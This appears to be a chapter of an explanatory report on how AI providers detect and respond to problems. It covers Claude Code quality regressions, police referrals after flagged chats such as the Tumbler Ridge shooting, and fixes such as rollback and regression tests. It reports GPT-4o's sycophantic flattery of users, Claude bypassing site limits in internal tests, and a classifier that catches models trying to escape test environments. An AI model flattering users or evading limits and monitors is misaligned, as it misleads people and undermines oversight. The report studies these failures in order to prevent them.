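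Feedback gave engineers a way around this. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, explained on Hacker News in April 2026 that staff can see a conversation once a user submits it with the "/bug" command. Cherny read five conversations that one user had submitted and found that every request had used high effort, so the lower default could not be the cause. On the turns where Claude had invented details, such as a version number, it had done no reasoning. Cherny suspected "adaptive thinking", a feature introduced in February that lets the model decide how much to reason. The user turned it off and soon reported similar failures. Anthropic's later report does not mention adaptive thinking, so it remains unclear whether the feature contributed to the complaints.

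Users also had few records. A commenter in bcherny's thread pointed out that Claude Code by default deleted the logs on a user's computer after 20 days, so most people had only their memories of how it had worked before.

The best-known outside analysis came from someone who did have logs. It appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, under an account linked to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, it covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. In those logs, Claude shifted from reading files before changing anything to editing sooner, and its measured depth of reasoning declined. Cherny replied that Anthropic had begun hiding the reasoning from users without reducing it, which could have skewed the analysis.

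That objection applies more to the measurements of reasoning than to the change in how often Claude read files before editing them. According to InfoQ, the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic later confirmed, although the postmortem does not verify every claim. The dates also do not match completely, since PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes Laurenzo as noticing the decline from February, before the first of the three changes.

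### Why users' reports were decisive

Anthropic says people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online ultimately allowed it to find and fix the 2026 faults. In 2025, users' reports helped it isolate the bugs, and complaints about Opus 3 led it to extend a rollback to that model.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a similar result in a different kind of system, a production agent whose 4,286 tests and 827 further checks all kept passing during most of its silent failures. The most productive way to detect these failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would, and the team made this a weekly half-hour exercise. The comparison favours the human observer because the paper selected incidents that the tests had missed.

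Complaints are hard to use as an alarm because many are wrong. When Anthropic admitted the Opus 4.1 fault in August 2025, Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* called it notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. A model's answers vary, and a run of bad ones can feel like a decline. That helps to explain why Anthropic took weeks to act on the early reports, but not why it lacked a way to match complaints with recent changes.

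A precise report can lead to a fix much faster. In a January 2026 Hacker News thread about an outside benchmark of Claude Code, an Anthropic employee thanked users for reporting a problem and wrote that the company had introduced a fault on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. The benchmark itself was weak evidence because it apparently ran only 50 tasks once a day. For a model that solves half of them, chance alone gives the daily score a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. A co-creator of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

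Programmers are also unusually good at noticing such faults, because they see broken code fail. The pharmacy's customers would have no comparable warning if a similar bug caused the assistant to make mistakes about drug combinations.

### Whether the 2025 remedies could have caught the 2026 faults

After the first episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on production systems, and better tools for investigating users' reports while preserving privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters. Seven months later, a commenter on Hacker News asked why those production checks had not caught the deletion bug or the length limit. Anthropic's second report does not address the question or mention the earlier promises.

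Of the faults, the length limit was the most likely to show up in better evaluations, since a broader set eventually revealed it. To catch the deletion bug, a test would have had to run through Claude Code itself, pause for over an hour and then continue. Continuous tests of the model on its servers would have missed it.

The lower effort setting was a different kind of failure because Anthropic's tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, and the company accepted this in return for speed. A more sensitive evaluation might have measured the loss more precisely, but the company would still have had to judge whether users would accept it.

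The measures Anthropic announced in April 2026 fit the second episode more closely. More staff will use the exact public version, and every change to Claude Code's instructions will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that might make the product less intelligent will get a longer trial and a gradual release. These steps could have caught the length limit before it reached everyone. Staff using the public version would have been less likely to notice the deletion bug, because the display change hid it in that version too.

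Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. When staff gave it the faulty code and the related repositories, it found the deletion bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but staff already knew the code contained a bug, and the report gives no figure for the reviewer's false alarms on sound code.

### What critical users said

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's first responses than about the faults. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) writes that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Several people called this gaslighting. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the postmortem but criticized the month's delay as "crummy". His team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. That figure is not comparable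 with Anthropic's 3%, which came from one evaluation of one instruction.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was secretly making Claude worse to save computing power. Anthropic has repeatedly denied degrading its models intentionally, and the evidence from both episodes points to bugs and misjudged product changes. But that denial covers only the models themselves. The company did deliberately lower the default effort, partly to reduce token use, and customers got worse results from an unchanged model. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Cherny's reply that a pop-up had told users about the change. Some users still missed it, and one commenter in bcherny's thread reported losing perhaps a day of work before discovering the new setting.

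Others defended the company. One Hacker News commenter found the second report clear and honest, and *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Willison, 2025) had welcomed the detail in the first. A more practical complaint was that Anthropic could change Claude Code's instructions without notice, even though customers had chosen the product based on benchmarks run with older instructions. The company has since opened new channels to explain its product decisions, but its April report does not promise notice of every change to the instructions.

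## Escalating dangerous conversations to people and to the police

The faults in Claude Code were in the product, so Anthropic could fix them by changing the software. Other flags concern dangers outside the product. If a user seems to be planning an attack on a school, a rollback will not help. Someone at the provider has to decide whether to tell the police, a parent or nobody, often based on text from a stranger. Reports to regulators about a malfunctioning model are a separate matter.

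### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles dangerous conversations in ChatGPT. Software first scans what users write and how they behave, using classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files by their digital fingerprints.

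Trained reviewers then look at each flagged conversation or account. They read the surrounding messages and check for patterns in the user's behaviour over time, because a sentence about killing someone could come from a novelist or from someone planning a murder. They can dismiss the case, lower its priority, ban the user or ask for a more detailed review.

If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and rates the overall risk using structured criteria, which it does not list. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The process has several possible outcomes, and a case can have more than one.

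| Outcome | When OpenAI uses it | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The risk is low or the user broke no rule | Nobody outside the company |
| Ban | The user committed a bannable offence | The user, who can appeal |
| Notice to a parent | A teenager with a linked account may be in acute distress | The parent, who does not get the conversation |
| Notice to a trusted contact | An adult may need support (in April, OpenAI planned to add this soon) | A person the user chose in advance |
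| Police referral | There is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others | The police |

A ban stops ChatGPT from helping the user, but the company can no longer see what that person does next unless it recognises them on a new account. A ban also leaves someone close to violence with any weapons they already have. OpenAI's description of its monitoring gives no figures for how many flags the software raises, how many people review them or how long a review takes.

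### What Anthropic and Google disclose

Anthropic has published more about when it may share data with the police than about how it decides whether to do so. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the privacy policy in force since September 10, 2026 lets Anthropic share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. This is broader than OpenAI's test, since it covers property and does not require the harm to be imminent. But the policy only permits sharing, so Anthropic's staff may apply a stricter test in practice.

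Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that Anthropic's policies do not specify who makes the decision, how quickly, what threshold applies, or what happens to conversations below it. Anthropic discloses more about organised misuse. Its *Threat intelligence report* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to measure how much more harm people did with Claude than they could have done without it. The report helps other companies recognise the same attackers, but ordinary users cannot learn from it what would lead Anthropic to call the police.

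Google's general policy on government requests lets it give information to an agency if it reasonably believes that doing so could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Google also tells Gemini users that human reviewers read some conversations, and its security researchers publish reports on hackers who misuse the model. These documents do not describe the steps between a flagged Gemini conversation and a call to the police.

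### Why almost all first flags are false

Nearly half of the flags from the pharmacy's model judge were wrong, even though about 4% of the answers it graded were bad. People planning serious violence are far rarer than that. Suppose a provider has a billion users and one in a million is dangerous. Its detector catches 95% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Users | Flagged | Not flagged |
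|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,999,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 999,000,000 |

Only about one in 1,050 flagged users is dangerous. Flagging every dangerous user would barely change that share, because it would add just 50 true flags. Halving the false-alarm rate would roughly double it, to about one in 530.

The calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

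odds after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity / false-alarm rate)

The odds that a conversation involves a dangerous person start at one to a million, and a flag from the detector multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.001, or 950. For nine out of ten police referrals to concern a dangerous person, the later stages must multiply the odds by about another 9,500.

Human review must also handle the volume of flags. If a million flags arrived in one month and each took five minutes to review, the work would take about 83,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 500 full-time reviewers.

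Suppose human review and the deeper investigation each clear 99% of the harmless users who reach them and escalate 90% of the dangerous ones.

| After this stage | Dangerous users remaining | Harmless users remaining | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | 950 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Human review | 855 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| Deeper investigation | about 770 | about 100 | 88% |

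Most users on the final list are dangerous, but the process has now missed about 230 of the 1,000 dangerous users, up from 50 after the first stage, because every stage that removes false alarms also removes some real threats.

These figures hold only if each stage can correct the previous one's mistakes. An investigator who reads the same few messages as the reviewer will tend to misread them in the same way, as the panels of model judges did in Kohli's tests. If the investigators cleared only 90% of the harmless users who reached them, about 1,000 would remain and most referrals would be false. To do better, they need information the reviewer didn't have, such as the rest of the conversation, the account's history or the person's other accounts.

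Providers can't measure these error rates well. They seldom learn whether a user whose conversation they dismissed went on to hurt someone. If the police step in and nobody is hurt, no one can be sure that anyone would have been hurt otherwise.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small community in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that police said about 25 other people were injured.

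O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account of the earlier events in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because, based on what it could see at the time, it did not identify "credible and imminent planning".

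The press reported an internal dispute that O'Leary's letter does not mention. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" and that the user's activity had not met it.

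If the Journal's account is right, detection and the first review both worked. The failure came at the last step, when people considered the case and disagreed about it. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed the outcome.

OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police and promised to improve the system. For those eight months, OpenAI's only safeguard against her was the ban, which she got around by opening the second account.

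O'Leary also writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before staff can treat the risk as imminent. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account to the police.

O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months" before the letter, which came 16 days after the attack, so OpenAI seems to have begun revising its criteria while the shooter was still planning or fantasising. The pharmacy's staff regrade old answers whenever they change their rubric, and OpenAI could likewise have gone back over recently banned accounts. O'Leary does not mention any such review. If the new criteria had been ready in time, a review might have led to a referral before February.

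It is harder to say whether the original decision was unreasonable, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many other users wrote similar things in June 2025 and never hurt anyone. Criteria loose enough to catch this account will also catch many of those users' accounts.

### Lawsuits and Canadian policy

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in federal court in California, and in September 2026 another 30 plaintiffs joined them, including teachers and students from the school. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The plaintiffs allege that the company was negligent in not reporting the chats to the police.

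OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It says the witnesses and records are there and the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health care and gun laws. If the court agreed, it would settle where the trial takes place but not whether a chatbot company has a duty to warn.

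British Columbia has sided with the plaintiffs. Premier David Eby accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation and called this disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). On September 21, Attorney General Niki Sharma announced the province's own lawsuit in California (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). The suit concerns the company's failure to notify the authorities, according to Moon (*OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

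In September the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were conversations between the shooter and ChatGPT, but it did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’*, 2026). An amended complaint that the plaintiffs filed on December 8 alleges that the shooter had played out the attack dozens of times in exchanges with the chatbot, and that it also helped her with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. McQue (2026), in *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*, reports that the filings quote chats and describe internal warnings at OpenAI.

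These are the plaintiffs' allegations. If they prove true, much will depend on which exchanges OpenAI's reviewers had read when the company decided not to call the police. Dozens of rehearsals of one attack would be far stronger evidence of planning than a few days of violent scenarios.

Canada's federal government had already introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and create crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, said its effectiveness would depend on the details. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

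After the Mother Jones article, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for harm involving AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said on September 29 that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

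### Counting referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or more than two a day. With the billion users in the earlier example, that would be roughly one referral for every five million users over the three months.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not give the number of referrals for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria have led to more of them. Rijo adds that OpenAI did not say which countries' police received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users or conversations they came from. Without the number of flags and bans, outsiders cannot work out how selective each stage of review is. Even arrests would be an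 imperfect measure, because the police may arrest someone who would never have acted, or correctly decide to help a dangerous person instead of arresting them.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support. One concerned cyberstalking in Florida, and the other a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in detention before his release on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

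The Brazilian case only weakly supports the claim. The man's lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The dates also imply his detention began around June 20, so this referral must have come before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to including referrals by country or the number of bans. OpenAI's existing *Trust & transparency* page shows that from January to June 2026 the company received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments and sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation. The page does not include the number of referrals OpenAI makes to the police on its own initiative.

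OpenAI has also added steps that do not involve the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

Anthropic's referrals are known mainly from press reports of individual cases. In Florida, a woman told Claude early on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report described in Constantin's earlier article, Anthropic's monitoring flagged the statements, and a human team reviewed them because of their severity and informed the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and prosecutors charged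 her with a felony. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary".

The month before, a man in San Francisco told Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Brinsa, drawing on The San Francisco Standard, writes that Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he was joking, and police had not arrested or charged him by September 4. An Anthropic spokesperson said the case showed the company's safeguards process "working as intended". Brinsa does not say when a reviewer first read the message, but more than three days is a long delay if a threat is imminent.

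In a third case, Anthropic gave the FBI data on a user in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters. Police visited the man and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

Two of these three threats were against Anthropic. Journalists may find such cases more interesting, and a company has good reason to take threats to its staff seriously. But only a breakdown by type of target could show whether Anthropic is as quick to report threats against other people.

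### Self-harm and Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known case of allegedly ignored flags is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. It also alleges that the flags led to no human action, and that nobody ended the conversations or contacted his parents.

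OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It argued that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. It also said that the complaint quoted his chats without full context.

The model's 100 suggestions that Adam seek help do not explain what the company did with the flags. If the alleged numbers are right, a system that counted flags by account could have identified Adam long before he died, even if each message looked ambiguous on its own. The case is one of several in which families blame ChatGPT for self-harm or suicide. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes relatives in a San Francisco courtroom, waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

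Suicide poses a different statistical problem from murder because users talk about it much more often. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people. The detector from the earlier example would flag about 1.4 million of them and a million other people, so about 59% of its flags would be correct. Even if it made no mistakes, reading each case for five minutes would take more than 3,000 full-time reviewers.

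OpenAI therefore leaves most of the response to the model. ChatGPT offers local crisis lines, encourages people to turn to professionals or people they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. In August 2025 the company said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month Altman wrote that OpenAI would make an exception for minors. It would try to reach a suicidal teenager's parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities where harm was imminent. The April 2026 account mentions police referral only for harm to others.

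An automated response can reach everyone at once, but it does little for a person who has already ignored it many times. Human reviewers could concentrate on these people, a much smaller group, for instance by looking first at accounts that are being flagged increasingly often.

### Where to set the threshold

One argument for a lower threshold is that the police may know things the company does not. The Decoder reports that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on Roblox, a gaming platform. Neither company could see what the other had, but an officer who received both reports and could also check for firearms or earlier calls to the address might have seen a pattern.

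Therapy offers a precedent for breaking confidentiality. Since the 1976 ruling in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, therapists in California have had a duty to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. That duty applies when there is an identifiable victim, whereas OpenAI no longer requires the user to name a target. OpenAI's reviewers have also never met the user, while therapists know their patients.

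Suppose a lower threshold led OpenAI's investigators to pass on 97% of the dangerous users who reached them, up from 90%, but to clear only 95% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. On the earlier figures, the police would receive reports on 60 more dangerous people and 400 more harmless ones. The change would be worthwhile only if reporting a dangerous person did, on average, at least seven times as much good as a false report did harm.

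Even when the danger is a massacre, a report does good only if the police can act on it. Often they can't hold someone who has written down a fantasy but committed no crime. If they prevent violence in one case out of ten, the good done by each success must outweigh the harm of about 70 false reports. The success rate may also fall as reports increase, because the same officers have to check all of them.

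A false report can do serious harm. The San Francisco user had to explain a joke to the police, while the Brazilian farmer lost almost two months of freedom before any trial. If his lawyer is right that investigators received only half of the conversation, they could not tell whether he had raised the violent ideas himself or was responding to ChatGPT. Providers could reduce this risk by always sending the full conversation, but this would expose more of the user's private life.

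An armed police response can itself be fatal, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. In The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States, about one in five of the people killed had shown signs of mental illness. The database does not show how often a welfare visit ends in a fatal shooting, and most do not. But these deaths are a strong reason not to treat a visit from armed officers as a harmless precaution, particularly for suicidal users.

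Privacy matters for safety too. People use chatbots to talk about violent or suicidal thoughts that they would not share with anyone else, and many may not know that a stranger can read a flagged chat. If they expect a police visit, some will stop talking about these thoughts or move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors, and the company will lose the chance to steer them towards help. The size of this effect is hard to measure because companies have no record of the conversations people avoid.

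Lawsuits may push companies to report too much. A missed attack has led to 37 claims and a suit from a province, while most people who receive an unnecessary police visit will never sue. A company that cares mainly about liability will therefore refer doubtful cases and leave the police to assess them.

A lower threshold for reporting is easiest to defend in cases that people have already examined. In June 2025, some employees who had discussed the shooter's messages wanted to call the police, but managers overruled them. OpenAI could send such disputed cases to an outside expert with a deadline of a few hours. This would add few referrals because few cases reach that stage. OpenAI could also make better use of the direct contacts with Canadian police that O'Leary promised. If officers there can check a report against their own records and send a mental health worker where that is safer,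 OpenAI can justify reporting cases it is less sure about.

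## Acting on a finding through rollback, new tests and incident reports

A police referral can deal with a dangerous user, but the company has to change the product if the fault is in the model or the software around it. Suppose the pharmacy's staff confirm that the assistant approves some dangerous combinations of medicines. They have five main ways to respond, listed roughly from fastest to slowest.

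| Response | Rough time | What the pharmacy could do |
|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Minutes to hours | Tell the assistant to refer every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist |
| Add a filter | Hours | Block any answer that calls a combination safe if the drug database disagrees |
| Switch off a feature | Hours to a day | Answer only questions about orders and opening hours |
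| Roll back | About a day | Restore last month's version of the assistant |
| Retrain | Weeks to months | Have the provider train the model to give correct answers |

The order can vary. A feature with a ready-made switch can go off in seconds, while a new filter may need days of testing.

### What each fix can break

New instructions apply to every conversation, including those that were going well. The length limit Anthropic added to Claude Code passed weeks of internal testing but still made the product worse. The model may also sometimes fail to follow an instruction. If the pharmacy's assistant follows its new instruction in nine cases out of ten, a tenth of the dangerous answers will still reach customers.

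A filter checks each answer or action before it takes effect, without changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Filters also block legitimate work. If the staff used the pharmacy's model judge as a filter, nearly half of the answers it blocked would be good, and a fifth of the bad answers would still get through.

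Switching off a feature stops the fault but also removes whatever was useful about the feature. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real sites. Anthropic therefore can't use those evaluations to see how Claude behaves on the live web, where customers use it. If the pharmacy's assistant stops discussing medicines, some customers will ask a general chatbot that has no drug database.

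A rollback restores a version whose faults the staff already know. It also undoes the new version's improvements, including any security fixes, and the old version may not work with tools that have changed since. A deployer can't roll back to a model the provider has retired. Rollback doesn't help with drift either, because last month's assistant would answer questions about a drug released this week no better than the current one.

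Retraining is the only one of the five that changes the model's tendencies. It is slow, and it can cause new faults because a change in training affects many kinds of answer at once. OpenAI removed the reward that gave ChatGPT its habit of mentioning goblins, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked up the same habit.

Companies therefore often combine a fast fix with a slow one. The fast fix can make the problem look solved, so nobody does the slow one.

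### Turning a failure into a permanent test

A fix can stop working when somebody edits the instructions again or the provider updates the model. The pharmacy can guard against this by turning the original failure into a test that every future version must pass.

The staff start with the conversation in which the assistant approved the two medicines, and remove anything that could identify the customer. They run it on the faulty version to check that the fault reappears. If it doesn't, they don't yet understand its cause. Next they write down what counts as a pass, such as warning the customer about the combination and suggesting they speak to a pharmacist.

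One conversation makes a narrow test, so the staff add variants with other medicines, other languages and longer chats. As with the reference prompts, they include some safe combinations. Finally, they run the whole set on both versions of the model to check that the faulty one fails and the repaired one passes.

Each prompt needs many runs, because a version that gives the dangerous answer 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20 runs in a 20-run test and about a 5% chance of passing all 60 in a 60-run test.

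Tests also raise false alarms, and these become more common as the collection grows. If the pharmacy has 200 tests and each wrongly fails a good version 1% of the time, 87% of good versions will fail at least one. The staff can rerun any failed test with fresh samples before blocking a release, but if they keep rerunning it until it passes, the test is worthless.

Some failures are hard to turn into tests because nobody has described them. On its alignment blog, OpenAI proposes having a reasoning model read real conversations, look for signs in users' reactions that an answer did not help, and then work out what went wrong. OpenAI reports that this can reveal misbehaviour even when the user is unaware of it. But the method depends on users reacting, and a user who believes a wrong answer may show no reaction.

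Questions the model once failed can also make poor tests if they end up in the training data. The model may learn the right answers to those questions without getting better at similar ones, so the staff should keep some variants of them out of training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI went through most of this process in 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in detail.

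The update used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

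The new version then went through the usual checks. Offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version and their results were compared with those for the old one. People seemed to like the update. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI was researching related problems.

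Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good metrics and launched the update because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because OpenAI had used thumbs-ups as part of both the model's training and its evaluation. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both.

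OpenAI began the launch on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed its instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

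The episode lasted about five days from launch to rollback, far less than either of Anthropic's. The sycophancy was obvious to many users, and OpenAI knew which update had preceded it. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a very large number of people to the fault. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed something odd had no announcement to connect it with.

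OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an opt-in early trial for users who want to give feedback. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (invented content) as reasons to stop a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when the A/B results looked good.

That promise addresses the decision that went wrong, but it is hard to apply. Testers may have doubts about many versions that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI has not published how often this happens. It also matters who has the authority to stop a release. A practical approach is to let a tester's doubt trigger a quick experiment. Staff could have taken a few hundred conversations in which the user was wrong and counted how often the old and new versions agreed with the user. The change was large enough for the public to notice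 over a weekend, so this experiment would probably have found it.

### How much harm a fault does before the fix

The number of harmful outputs depends on how many conversations there are, how often they go wrong and how long the fault lasts:

harmful outputs = traffic × failure rate × (time to detect + time to fix)

If a service handles ten million conversations a day and one in 10,000 contains a harmful output, that is 1,000 harmful outputs a day. If staff take ten days to detect the fault and one day to fix it, the service will have produced 11,000 of them.

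| Change to the example | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 11,000 |
| Fix in half a day | 10,500 |
| Detect in five days | 6,000 |
| Release the new version to 1% of users until the fault is found and fixed | 110 |

Faster rollbacks hardly help here because detection takes up most of the time. A gradual release helps far more, but only if staff closely monitor the small group using the new version. If they wait for complaints, they will receive about 1% as many as a full release would have produced, and detection may take longer.

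The ten days are what one would expect from random sampling. If staff review 1,000 conversations a day and one in 10,000 is bad, they will find one every ten days on average. In that time the service produces 10,000 failures. This number does not depend on the failure rate. A fault ten times as rare takes ten times as long to find, but it also does a tenth of the harm each day. On average, the number of failures up to and including the first one in the sample is simply

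traffic ÷ number of conversations reviewed

or here, ten million divided by 1,000. Doubling the number of reviews halves it. If the reviewers recognise only 80% of the failures they see, it rises to 12,500. It rises further if the staff want to see several cases before they act.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. If a fault grows over time, as Anthropic's routing bug did, staff have to calculate each day's failures separately and add them up.

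A fix protects only later users, not the people who have already received one of the 11,000 harmful outputs. If the pharmacy still has its logs, it can search them for similar answers and phone the customers who received them. When the answers contain dangerous advice about medicines, phoning those customers may matter more than the rollback.

### Harms that nobody can undo

If nobody fixed the fault in this example, it would produce 365,000 harmful outputs in a year. Fixing it after eleven days prevents 97% of them. The process works well because the fault keeps recurring, so staff can use evidence from the early cases to protect later users. It works best when the company can also put the early cases right, for example by correcting a wrong order.

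If one conversation in a billion leads to an irreversible disaster, a model that handles ten million conversations a day has about a 10% chance of such a disaster in any eleven-day period. A random sample of 1,000 conversations a day would include such a conversation about once every 2,700 years. The staff would almost certainly learn of the problem from the disaster itself. They could then prevent a second one, but this would help little if the first had already done most of the damage.

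For harms like these, the company has to stop the action before it happens. It can limit the model's access, require a person's approval, or use a filter like Anthropic's to block the action. Reviewing past conversations helps only if milder, more common failures come before the disaster. A coding agent that might one day delete a company's records may first delete many unimportant files, and staff who investigate those cases have a chance to act in time.

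Rollback can only partly remedy many harms. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within a day, but it could not undo a resignation or break-up that the sycophantic version had encouraged.

### When companies have to report an incident

Other companies and governments can learn from a near miss only if they hear about it. California and the European Union already require some incident reports, and New York will start doing so in January 2027.

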